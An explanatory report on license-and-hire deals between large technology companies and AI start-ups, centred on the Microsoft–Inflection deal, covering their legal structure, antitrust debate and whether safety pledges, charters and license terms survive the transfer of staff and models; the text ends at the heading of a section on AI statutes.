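# License-and-Hire Deals in AI and Their Effect on Safety Commitments and Charters

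## How a license-and-hire deal works and what AI safety commitments are

In a license-and-hire deal, a large technology company pays a start-up for permission to use its technology and hires most of its key staff, but does not buy the company. Microsoft made such a deal with the chatbot developer Inflection in March 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have since made similar ones, the largest worth up to $20 billion. Lawyers and investors also call the arrangement a reverse acquihire, a HALO deal (from "hire and license out") or a "pracquisition" (because it is practically an acquisition).

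In this report, "the incumbent" means the large company in such a deal, and "the remaining company" means the start-up after its key staff have left. The start-up normally survives their departure, often under new managers.

Most public argument about these deals concerns competition, particularly whether incumbents use them to absorb rivals without the review a merger would face. The deals also raise a question about safety, because many AI developers have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, to hold back models that lack adequate safeguards, or to put a public mission ahead of profit. A license-and-hire deal takes people and technology out of a company that may have made such promises, without acquiring the company itself. Whether the promises carry over to the hiring company depends on the terms of the deal and the kind of promise. Few published sources address this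 directly, so much of the safety argument has to be inferred from how the deals work.

### Acquisition, acquihire and license-and-hire deal

The law review article *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) treats a company as a combination of assets, people and a legal structure. The type of transaction determines what the buyer takes of each.

In a full acquisition, the buyer purchases the company's shares, or enough of them to control it. The company, now owned by the buyer, keeps its technology, staff and liabilities, including debts, customer contracts and pending lawsuits. The sellers divide the price according to the shares they hold, whether they are founders, engineers or outside investors.

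An acquihire is the purchase of a whole company mainly to get its staff. Legally it is an ordinary acquisition, so the buyer also takes on the shares, technology and liabilities, even if it has little use for them. Hutchinson draws on earlier work by the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky to explain why buyers in the 2010s bought companies instead of just recruiting their engineers. Founders gained more prestige in Silicon Valley from selling a start-up than from quitting one, and they wanted their venture capital backers to get some money back. There was also a tax advantage, because engineers can treat money they receive for shares as a capital gain, while a signing bonus counts as income.

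A license-and-hire deal separates the staff, technology, shares and liabilities that an acquihire keeps together. The incumbent hires the start-up's staff through job offers and licenses its technology, which the start-up still owns. The license is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up may license the same technology to others. The shareholders keep their shares, or the incumbent buys a minority of them. The remaining company keeps its liabilities, except any that the incumbent agrees to take on.

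License-and-hire deals also distribute money differently from acquisitions. Hutchinson finds that the gains often go mainly to the founders and engineers the incumbent hires, through their new pay packages. Investors and the employees who stay behind receive some money through the license fee, but generally far less than they would have received if the company had been bought. Fortune's *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (2025) describes the resentment this causes. Start-up employees accept shares as part of their pay on the understanding that the founders will look after them in a sale. "If that social compact fails, the whole system fails," the venture investor Daniel Dart told the magazine.

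According to Hutchinson, incumbents accept this awkwardness to move quickly and avoid merger review. US law requires companies to report large acquisitions to the antitrust agencies and wait before closing them, a requirement known as premerger notification. A deal that doesn't transfer control of a company is generally not subject to this requirement, so the engineers can start work at once.

### Microsoft and Inflection, part by part

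Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022. The company trained its own large language models and offered Pi, a free chatbot that it promoted for its emotional intelligence. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The most detailed official account of the agreements behind the announcement is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which examined the deal as a possible merger. The public version omits the sums and headcounts.

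The job offers were the core of the deal. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist. Microsoft told the CMA that no offer depended on any other and that it had set no minimum number of acceptances. Almost the whole team moved to Microsoft, though some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. The CMA explained that teams are so valuable in this industry because language models go out of date quickly unless skilled people keep developing them, so a start-up's existing intellectual property is unlikely to keep its value once those people leave.

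The second part was the non-exclusive license. It gave Microsoft the right to use Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on the date of the agreement, including everything relevant to building language models and chatbots. Inflection remained the owner. The CMA withheld the itemized list of licensed property, so its decision doesn't show whether Microsoft received a copy of the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. This would matter for safety because anyone who holds the weights can run and modify the model.

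A company that mainly wants the people may still pay for a license to avoid lawsuits over what they know. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted its new employees to be free to use their know-how without the risk of litigation. Engineers may take their general skills to a new employer, but not the old employer's code or trade secrets. A license removes the need to separate the two, which is hard when most of a team moves together and goes on doing similar work.

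Hutchinson argues that the license fee in effect buys off investors' legal claims. Directors have a fiduciary duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, not their own, so a board that lets the company's best people, including its founders, leave for a competitor risks a lawsuit. The fee gives the company money that the board can pass on to shareholders, and it allows the board to present the transaction as a genuine sale of rights to technology.

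The two explanations fit together, and neither requires the incumbent to want the technology for its own sake. Hutchinson's best evidence that incumbents sometimes don't want it is Google's deal with the chatbot company Character.AI. People working on AI at Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that they did not know what Google would do with the technology it had licensed. But the license is not always a formality. Nvidia announced a processor incorporating the chip start-up Groq's technology less than three months after licensing it, as Senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) note in a letter to Nvidia's chief executive.

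In the third part of the Inflection deal, Inflection and its shareholders waived any claims against Microsoft for approaching and hiring Inflection's staff, in exchange for a separate payment. Without the waiver, Inflection could have tried to sue Microsoft for raiding its workforce.

Hutchinson puts the total at around $650 million, with $620 million for the license and $30 million for the waiver. These figures come from an investment newsletter and cannot be checked against the CMA's decision because of its redactions. If they are right, nearly all the money that could reconcile investors to the deal came through the license. The same newsletter reported that the first group of investors would get back 1.5 times their $225 million and the second group 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. Those returns add up to about $1.77 billion, nearly three times the reported price, so the $650 million alone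 cannot have covered them. Hutchinson does not explain the difference.

Microsoft also increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. This was probably meant to keep the remaining company running while it looked for a new business, though the published decision gives no reason. Microsoft had an interest in keeping Inflection running because that would support the claim that nobody had bought it. Microsoft did argue to the CMA that Inflection remained in control of its own commercial future.

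The last part was a transition services agreement. Microsoft agreed to have some of the people it had just hired give Inflection engineering and technical support for a limited period. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement, and the new staff needed help from the old staff to keep things running because much of the working knowledge had left with the old team.

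Microsoft did not take Pi, its users or the brand. It told the CMA that buying the whole company was not an option because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second. The CMA accepted this explanation only "to an extent", noting that some internal documents pointed to additional motives, which it redacted. It treated the package as a merger but found that it did not harm competition.

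### The main deals since 2024

Later deals also combined hiring with a payment, but their other terms varied. Google took a license from Character.AI and also invested in it directly. Meta's deal with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models, is a borderline case. According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the antitrust agencies, Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of Scale's shares and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The letter mentions no license. The senators and Hutchinson still count it among these deals because Meta obtained Scale's leadership without buying control. Hutchinson considers it more favorable to existing investors than the usual deal because Meta, as a shareholder, now also benefits if Scale's value rises.

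Reports of the price of the Groq deal differ. Groq announced the license in December 2025 without naming a sum, and Warren and Blumenthal give $20 billion, citing CNBC. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia disclosed in its annual filing that it paid $13 billion at closing and owed another $4 billion within a year, for a total of $17 billion. Pay packages for the new employees might account for the $3 billion difference, since accountants normally book those as wages, but this is a guess.

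The filing also shows that Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the Groq price as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill. Goodwill is the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any separately identifiable asset. Under US accounting rules, it includes the value of an experienced workforce and any advantage the buyer expects from combining the two businesses, so the $14.4 billion is not a price for the staff alone. Still, technology made up only about 15% of the two amounts in a deal that both companies presented as a technology license. Under the same rules, a company records new goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia appears to have accounted for the deal as the acquisition of a business, although it bought no company. The accounting definition does not determine how antitrust law classifies the deal.

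Nvidia's deal with Poolside, a developer of AI models for coding, departs furthest from the Inflection pattern. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive license to the software Poolside uses to build its models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees and invested $1 billion in the company at a valuation of $12 billion before the new money, for a stake of just under 8%. Poolside's three founders are staying, whereas in most earlier deals the founders were the first to leave. In a letter to its investors, Poolside said that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire", and that it would pass the $6 billion on to them by the end of 2027. The terms come from that letter, which the newsletter Newcomer obtained. Bloomberg and The Information later confirmed them, according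 to Forkast.

| Incumbent and start-up | Date | Reported sum | Staff | License | Equity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Almost the whole team, including two of three founders | Non-exclusive | None reported | CMA; Hutchinson |
| Amazon, Adept | June 2024 | No price given; investors recovered their $414 million | Co-founders and much of the core engineering team | License to its AI models | None reported | Hutchinson |
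| Google, Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Co-founders and several key employees | License to its technology | Direct investment, size not given | Hutchinson; U.S. Senate |
| Meta, Scale AI | June 2025 | More than $14 billion | Chief executive and other senior staff | None mentioned | 49% | U.S. Senate |
| Google, Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and research staff | Non-exclusive | None reported | U.S. Senate |
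| Nvidia, Enfabrica | September 2025 | More than $900 million in cash and stock | Chief executive and other key employees | Non-exclusive | Nvidia was already an investor | Hutchinson; Dina |
| Nvidia, Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Founder, president and other staff | Non-exclusive | None reported at signing | The Energy Mag; Warren and Blumenthal |
| Nvidia, Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion for the license | Job offers to 109 people; founders stay | Non-exclusive | $1 billion investment | Dina |

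The sums are not strictly comparable. The Scale AI figure is a price for shares, the Poolside figure covers the license alone, and the Enfabrica figure includes the pay of the people who moved.

The Poolside deal appears to be the latest large one signed, but Nvidia may add another. Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* report of October 2026, describes early talks between Nvidia and Reflection AI, a start-up that builds tools to automate software development and in which Nvidia has already invested $800 million. The two companies were considering several forms of deal, including a license combined with hiring, and the talks could still fail.

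### Kinds of safety commitment

A safety commitment is any promise by an AI developer about safe development, from a public pledge to a legal duty. Commitments differ in precision and in outside accountability, meaning how far people outside the company, such as regulators, courts, evaluators or the public, can check its conduct and impose consequences.

The loosest kind of safety commitment is the public pledge, a statement of intent that a company makes alone or with others. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Microsoft and Inflection, made voluntary commitments at the White House, one of which was to have experts inside and outside the company test new systems before release.

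A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set stricter security and deployment measures for each higher level. Such a framework needs staff who can design and run the tests and interpret the results.

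A charter states a lab's mission and the limits it accepts in pursuing it, whereas a safety framework deals with particular models and tests. A charter may or may not be legally binding. The best-known example is the one OpenAI published in 2018. OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab, promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Artificial general intelligence means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

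Some developers build a commitment into their corporate form. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. Directors of an ordinary company have much less room to give up profit for the public good. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

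A company can also make a safety commitment in a contract. When Google bought the London AI lab DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders, including Suleyman, reportedly secured a promise that Google would not use its technology for military purposes. That was a full acquisition, but a license can contain similar terms, because the owner of a technology may permit some uses and forbid others. The CMA's decision omits most of the Inflection license's terms, and whether they restricted what Microsoft could do with the models is not public.

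Finally, a commitment can be a statutory duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The categories overlap, since developers had been publishing frameworks voluntarily for two years before California required them to, and each company still decides much of what its framework contains.

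## Four views on what these deals do to safety

Four positions cover most of the argument over license-and-hire deals. Critics say the deals transfer capability to the incumbent without the safety commitments that came with it. Defenders consider the deals ordinary hiring and licensing. Skeptics of voluntary commitments doubt that the commitments were worth much to begin with. Competition specialists think the main harm is reduced competition and want antitrust law to address it. Of the four groups, only the skeptics write mainly about safety.

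### The promises stay with an emptied company

Critics argue that these deals separate a start-up's safety promise from the small group of people able to build powerful models. When those people leave, the incumbent that hires them gains their ability without having made the promise. The start-up is still committed to it, but lacks the staff to carry it out and may soon have no advanced model to apply it to.

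*Reverse Acqui-Hires and the Quiet Consolidation of Big Tech* (Shannon, 2026), an article for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Groq after its deal with Nvidia as a "legally independent husk". Roughly 80% of Groq's engineers reportedly moved to Nvidia, and Shannon doubts that Groq can still develop its technology well enough to compete. The article deals only with competition, and Groq designs chips, not the AI models that safety frameworks cover. The example therefore shows how much a company can lose in such a deal, but not what happens to its safety commitments.

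An article from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, comes closer to the safety argument. In *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, Siegel Singh (2026) argues that when regulators don't examine these deals, the market offers less diverse technology, which will, among other effects, "reduce safety". Siegel Singh doesn't explain how. Perhaps fewer independent labs would try fewer ways of making AI safe, but that is a different worry from a deal leaving safety commitments behind.

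In an essay for the competition policy publication ProMarket, Hannah Pittock writes that the scarcest resource in advanced AI is a small number of researchers who can design models, manage their training and "solve alignment problems", which means getting models to do what their developers intend. If so, some of the same people make models powerful and safe, and a start-up can lose both kinds of expertise in one deal. This supports the critics' account of the remaining company more than their account of the incumbent, which gains the safety expertise along with the rest.

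The Inflection deal both supports the critics' argument and shows a limit to it. In July 2023, Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* described safety as the reason for founding the company and said that an internal safety team continuously tested its models. Eight months later, almost the whole staff left for Microsoft. Fridman (2026) writes in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* that Microsoft took up Inflection's old mission while new managers turned the start-up toward selling to businesses. But by "mission" Fridman means the founders' plan for a personal chatbot, and the transfer of that plan doesn't show that the safety promises moved too. Microsoft had, however, made the same White House commitments as Inflection, so those at least covered both companies. The critics' case is stronger where a start-up has promised more than the incumbent has.

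Siegel Singh also reports that Google, then Scale AI's largest client, and OpenAI ended contracts with Scale after the Meta deal because they feared their proprietary information would reach Meta. The two companies could protect themselves by withdrawing their business, but members of the public who rely on a start-up's safety pledge usually have nothing comparable to withdraw.

### Ordinary hiring and licensing

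Defenders of the deals see them as people changing jobs and a company licensing its technology, both of which are common. Kevin Kwok, who proposed the name HALO in the 2025 KwokChain essay *The HALO Effect*, wrote there that the buyers "don't acquire the company".

Nvidia has defended the Groq deal in similar terms. A spokesperson quoted in The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* called it "a prime example of the American system working as designed" and said it benefits innovation, entrepreneurs and consumers. The Next Web objects that this defends the result without addressing whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review. It also reports that Groq has been raising $650 million to rebuild around its remaining staff and business, and if Groq succeeds, "husk" will have been too strong a description of the company.

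Think tanks that favor light regulation have made the case at greater length. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* argues that the speed of these deals is valuable in an industry where competitors quickly overtake the leaders. It adds that founders and venture investors depend on being able to sell, and that these deals gave them an alternative when merger enforcement became stricter. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust*, which introduces an April 2026 article for its blog, Truth on the Market, argues that the deals also preserve workers' freedom to change jobs and protect founders' reputations. It argues that their effects on market structure are too fleeting to justify intervention under Section 7, the US ban on acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition.

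The evidence that talent doesn't stay comes mainly from older, conventional acquihires. Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues (2025), in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, review studies which found that employees who arrive through an acquihire leave at much higher rates than other workers. In one study, the most senior and best educated were the most likely to leave. Departing employees take ideas with them, so knowledge may spread instead of remaining with one incumbent. Caminade and colleagues, who work for an economic consultancy, also stress that a start-up may have had poor prospects without a deal. They cite the CMA's findings that Inflection's chatbot had stopped gaining users and that the company had limited ability to raise the money its models needed.

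These writers don't apply their points to safety, but some of them apply well. A start-up that runs out of money can't keep its safety promises either, so some deals are fairly compared with the company closing or selling its technology to whoever will pay. Freedom to change jobs also protects safety in one respect, because it lets researchers leave a lab that has broken its promises.

Defenders could add that incumbents employ more safety staff than start-ups and have more to lose from an accident, including customers and a valuable brand. This is the weakest part of their case. A large safety team may have no power to delay a product, and a company with many sources of income can survive a scandal or a fine that would ruin a start-up.

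### Promises that were already weak

People who doubt the value of voluntary commitments have a different reason not to worry about the deals. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a July 2026 report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful, and it gave even the top-ranked company a C+.

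In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher blames the system rather than careless people for weakened commitments. A company that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors that don't, and the temptation to relax a commitment grows with the money at stake. The companies also write their own rules and judge whether they have followed them. Gallagher draws on recent evidence from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including Holden Karnofsky's account of why Anthropic gave up part of its original Responsible Scaling Policy, which he helped design.

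The Federation of American Scientists, which published the worry that license-and-hire deals reduce safety, has also published a reason to think that many of the promises at risk were never secure. A September 2026 post on its website warned that treating soft law, meaning rules nobody can enforce, as a permanent solution would lead to a decade of voluntary commitments without accountability.

If commitments erode at companies that keep their founders, staff and models, a deal destroys only what erosion would have left of the promise. This is an inference, since neither Axios nor Gallagher is writing about license-and-hire deals. It is persuasive for public pledges and safety frameworks, which a company can usually rewrite by itself, but less so for a contract term or a statutory duty, which someone outside the company may be able to enforce. Even a weak promise has some use if it is in writing.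 The Future of Life Institute could not have shown that companies had retreated if the companies had not first said where they stood.

### Competition as the real harm

Another group of writers and officials objects that the deals let a dominant company absorb a rival before anyone reviews the effect on the market. Fridman argues that a start-up's most valuable assets are its know-how and business information, which its employees carry with them. On this view, hiring nearly all the employees should count as acquiring assets, and the companies should have to notify the authorities before closing the deal.

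Pittock doubts that notification would be enough. Antitrust law normally treats hiring leniently, as the purchase of an input like steel or electricity. But Pittock argues that when a start-up's ability to compete lies almost entirely in its research team, the team is the competitor, and an authority that treats it as an input may clear the deal for the wrong reason. An article published by NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, reaches a compatible conclusion from existing law. Section 7 has always required predictions, so it can take account of a start-up that matters because of what it may become.

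Senior US officials also suspect evasion. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency was beginning to check whether companies were using these deals to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Two months later the agency's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements, according to Koenig's *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

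These writers and officials discuss competition because that is what antitrust law covers. They don't argue that the law should ignore safety, but there is a reasonable case for limiting it to competition. Competition authorities know how to analyze markets, not how to test models, and a narrow legal standard makes their decisions easier to predict and to challenge in court. Legislators who want safety commitments to survive a deal could write a safety law that requires this.

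Protecting competition does not necessarily protect safety, though. More independent labs would give customers and researchers more labs to choose from, including labs with stricter commitments. But if Gallagher is right that competitive pressure is what weakens commitments, an antitrust policy that keeps more labs competing may also sustain that pressure. A deal could then harm competition and slightly help safety, or the reverse.

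### The talent-hoarding model

Economists have also asked whether an incumbent might hire a team mainly to keep it away from a rival. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025) call this talent hoarding in *Startup Acquisitions* and use a mathematical model to show when it would be profitable. Their model describes an acquihire, but they note that hiring a team directly, as Microsoft did at Inflection, can have similar effects.

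The model has a start-up and two equally strong incumbents that compete with each other. The start-up is in an unrelated market, so that neither incumbent can be buying it to eliminate a competitor. Each incumbent is either a good or a poor match for the start-up's team, and only that incumbent knows which. A good match creates value, because the incumbent's profit with the team exceeds what the incumbent and the start-up would earn separately. A poor match makes the incumbent somewhat more efficient but destroys value overall, because the team would have earned more in its own start-up.

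The incumbents discover the start-up one after the other. The first can make an offer, and the second gets a chance only if there is no deal. The second has no later bidder to worry about, so it buys only if the start-up is a good match. The first has to consider what its rival might do, which can make an otherwise bad purchase worthwhile.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose each incumbent earns 100 if nobody buys the start-up, and the start-up earns 10, which is also its price. A poorly matched incumbent that buys it earns 105 before paying the price and 95 after, so the purchase costs it 5. But if it holds back and its rival turns out to be a good match, the stronger rival will push its profit down to 80, a loss of 20. Paying 5 to avoid a possible loss of 20 makes sense if the chance of that loss is at least one in four. In general, a poorly matched first incumbent buys when

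λ ≥ (S + N − L) / (N − R)

where λ is the probability that the rival is a good match, S is the start-up's profit and price, N is an incumbent's profit if nobody buys, L is its profit with a poorly matched team before paying the price, and R is its profit if a well-matched rival gets the team.

The model also explains why hoarding people is worse than hoarding technology. An incumbent that bought a technology just to keep it from a rival could later license it to that rival, and both would gain. It can't sell its employees' labor like that, so the best it can do is try to stop them from joining the rival. In a license-and-hire deal, the non-exclusive license may leave the technology available to others, but the team can work for only one employer at a time.

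Consumers lose the start-up's product but can still be better off overall if the incumbent becomes more efficient and passes on some of the benefit. Suppose consumers receive benefits worth 60 with no deal, 70 after a good match and 54 after a poor one. If the chance of a good match is below 25%, poorly matched incumbents don't hoard, and only the beneficial deals happen. Above 37.5%, good matches are common enough to outweigh the poor ones. The deals leave consumers worse off on average only when the chance is between those two figures. An authority that can't tell good matches from poor ones therefore can't infer much about harm to consumers from the possibility of hoarding.

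Benkert and colleagues also find that hoarding is less likely if both incumbents know about the start-up and bid at the same time, or if the founders can bargain for a high price. It disappears when the number of competitors grows very large, and it becomes more likely when a dominant company faces a challenger. The basic version of their model describes small, young, little-known start-ups, so it fits Inflection poorly, since investors had valued that company at $4 billion. Even so, the same economists call for closer scrutiny of these deals in AI in a later article, summarized in PYMNTS's *Acquihires* (2025).

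*Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?*, from the antitrust newsletter Competition on the Merits, objects on legal grounds that antitrust law deals with harm from lost competition, and that a team being less productive than it would be elsewhere is a different kind of loss. On the facts, it also finds it implausible that only one incumbent would know about a team worth billions of dollars. Caminade and colleagues add that AI companies face such pressure to innovate that a poorly matched buyer is unlikely.

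Both also point out that unhappy employees can leave. Pittock replies that later departures don't bring back the start-up, its capital or the experiments it would have run. Contracts may also make leaving difficult. FTC Commissioner Mark Meador has warned that the deals carry more competitive risk when contract terms restrict workers, according to the law firm Proskauer's *FTC focus antitrust spotlight on acqui hires noncompetes*.

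The model contains no accidents, safety research or safety commitments, and a "good match" means only a profitable one. A well-matched team might help an incumbent build a dangerous AI system sooner, while a hoarded team might sit idle and slow everyone down. An incumbent might also hoard safety researchers whom another lab would have used better. Because the model can't distinguish these cases, critics can cite it for a motive behind some deals, but not as evidence that the deals make AI less safe.

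Caminade and colleagues describe a related model by Heski Bar-Isaac, Justin Johnson and Volker Nocke that does include a company's mission. In this model, employees value working for a start-up whose mission they share, and an incumbent that acquires the whole company may not have to compensate them for losing that. But the model includes only the mission's benefit to employees and omits its value to people outside the company, which is the point of a safety charter.

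### Questions that divide the views

The disagreements come down to five questions, most of them about facts or law.

- Whom does a safety commitment bind? If it binds only the company that made it, the critics are right that a deal can leave it behind. If it also binds the people who move, or comes with the license to the model, much less is lost.
- What happened to the commitments in practice? Defenders would expect good safety practices to move with the staff. Skeptics would expect little change, because the commitments had little effect before the deal.
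- Do incumbents face weaker safety demands than start-ups? The critics' case depends partly on the answer, since a move to a company with stricter duties could improve safety even if the start-up's own promise lapsed.
- Can the mere threat of a move weaken a charter? A board may hesitate to enforce its mission if the staff can leave together for an incumbent. The damage would then occur without any deal, and a study of completed deals would miss it.
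- Can any existing review detect the problem? Fridman wants regulators to consider whether the incumbent has taken over what the start-up used to do, which would at least make them compare the business before and after. But a deal can end a safety commitment without harming competition, and a merger authority would then have no obvious ground to object.

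## Whether commitments bind the company, the people or the model

A safety commitment normally binds the legal entity that made it. It does not follow employees who leave, and it applies to a new user of the model only if a contract or statute requires it. The start-up still exists as a legal entity after a license-and-hire deal, so most of its commitments formally remain in force. But they may cover very little, because most of the staff and possibly a copy of the model are now at another company.

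In such a deal, staff may leave the start-up, the start-up may license its technology, and the incumbent may buy a minority stake. How each of these affects a commitment depends on the kind of commitment.

### Public pledges

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments of 2023 in three rounds, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies including Nvidia and Scale AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

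All five incumbents in the table above had therefore signed pledges before they made their deals. Of the eight start-ups, only Inflection and Scale AI had. In the other six deals, staff moved from a company that had not signed to one that had. This counts against the criticism that the deals leave promises behind, although two of the six start-ups, Groq and Enfabrica, design chips and had little reason to sign.

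The pledges don't cover every model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* explains that, where the July text mentions particular models, it applies only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then on the market. Wang and colleagues point out that, for the September group, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own "current most advanced model". If "current" means at the time of each release, a license could take a model out of scope, because a start-up's best model may be weaker than the incumbent's. If it means September 2023, almost any serious model built since then is in scope at both companies.

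The commitments contain no terms on successors, licensees or departing employees, and no means of enforcement. The companies said they would follow them until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" were in place. It is unclear whether the state laws described below meet that condition.

The second major pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, names 16 organizations, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft but not Nvidia (AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)). The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. Inflection is the only start-up from the table among the original 16, and it signed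 two months after almost all of its team went to Microsoft.

The Seoul text covers only "frontier AI", which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That standard rises as the field advances, so if the company left after a license-and-hire deal stops training large models, the commitments will soon cover none of its models. The company can reach that point without breaking any commitment.

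The Seoul signatories also promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carrying out their other commitments. This is the closest either pledge comes to a rule about staffing. A company that lost its safety team and went on releasing frontier models without replacing it would break this promise. But the promise would not require the incumbent to give the people it hired any safety role.

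Licensing is harder to classify. The signatories agreed not to deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set, but the text doesn't define "deploy", so a start-up could argue that giving a model's weights to one licensee isn't deployment. Selling a minority stake doesn't affect either pledge, because the signatory is the same company with a new shareholder.

Neither pledge binds the executives who spoke for the companies. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* listed Suleyman, as Inflection's chief executive, among those due at the White House meeting on the pledges. Inflection made the promise, so it did not bind Suleyman when he moved to Microsoft, which had made its own. But people can make promises in their own names. In 2018 Suleyman and the other two founders of DeepMind signed a pledge not to help develop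 lethal autonomous weapons. A personal pledge still applies when the person changes employers, but no court will enforce it, and an employer can give the work to someone else.

### Frameworks, charters and corporate form

A voluntary safety framework is company policy, so the company can rewrite it, and people who move to an incumbent work under the incumbent's framework from their first day. The same is true of a charter, unless the founders wrote its terms into a contract or into the certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a company and sets its basic rules.

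Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the public benefit named in the company's charter, and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Under the statute, directors owe customers and members of the public no duty on account of the public benefit.

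The balancing duty matters most when the board decides whether to approve the license, because the directors must then consider the public benefit as well as the price. They have wide discretion, since an informed and disinterested decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A founder who votes on the license while negotiating a job with the incumbent is not disinterested, and a shareholder could challenge the decision on that basis. But shareholders, who have the right to object on behalf of the mission, often have a financial reason not to, because they receive the license fee.

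After the deal, directors who resign no longer owe the duty, but their replacements do. Ordinary employees never owed it. The incumbent's directors don't acquire it when their company licenses technology.

A minority stake has more effect on a mission written into a charter than on a pledge. An incumbent with 2% of a public benefit corporation gains the right to sue over its mission. Nvidia's stake of just under 8% in Poolside would be large enough if Poolside were a Delaware public benefit corporation. But an incumbent is more likely to use its votes than to sue. Since 2020, Delaware has let holders of a simple majority of the shares remove the public benefit from the certificate, down from two thirds, so a shareholder with 49% of the votes would need just over 1% more from others.

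#### Does the license need a shareholder vote?

Under Delaware law, holders of a majority of a company's shares must approve any sale, lease or exchange of "all or substantially all" of its property and assets. A non-exclusive license probably doesn't meet that test, because the start-up keeps the technology. The start-up's employees are not its property, so their departure isn't a sale of assets.

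A shareholder could make the opposite argument from *Gimbel v. Signal Companies* (1974), where the Delaware Court of Chancery asked whether the assets were vital to the company's operations, and whether their sale was out of the ordinary and substantially affected the company's existence and purpose. A license combined with the loss of nearly all the staff arguably has that effect. But the *Gimbel* test measures how much property a company has disposed of, and here the company has kept its property. In *Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International* (2004), the same court read "substantially all" narrowly, to mean essentially everything. An exclusive, perpetual license to all of a start-up's technology would be a much closer case.

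Investors' contracts often also distinguish between exclusive and non-exclusive licenses. The model certificate of incorporation published by the US National Venture Capital Association treats an exclusive license of substantially all the assets like a sale of the company, which gives investors a right to be paid out, but it does not list a non-exclusive license. A non-exclusive license may therefore avoid a shareholder vote and an automatic payout, in addition to any advantage in merger review.

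A shareholder vote would be a weak safeguard for a safety mission, because shareholders would be voting on a deal that pays them and no rule obliges them to consider anyone else.

#### Terms in the license

A contract is the most direct way to make a commitment follow a model. A start-up can license its model on the condition that the incumbent tests it before release, or never uses it for weapons. The condition binds the incumbent, and the remaining company can sue or end the license if the contract allows it.

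The condition has three weaknesses. Outsiders usually can't enforce it unless the contract gives them that right, and the two companies can agree to drop it. The remaining company may also depend on the incumbent for money, as Inflection did when Microsoft extended its credit. The condition also covers only the licensed technology, so it may not apply to a new model that the incumbent's new employees build from their general know-how. Since language models go out of date quickly, that could happen within a year or so.

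### How AI statutes define the responsible developer

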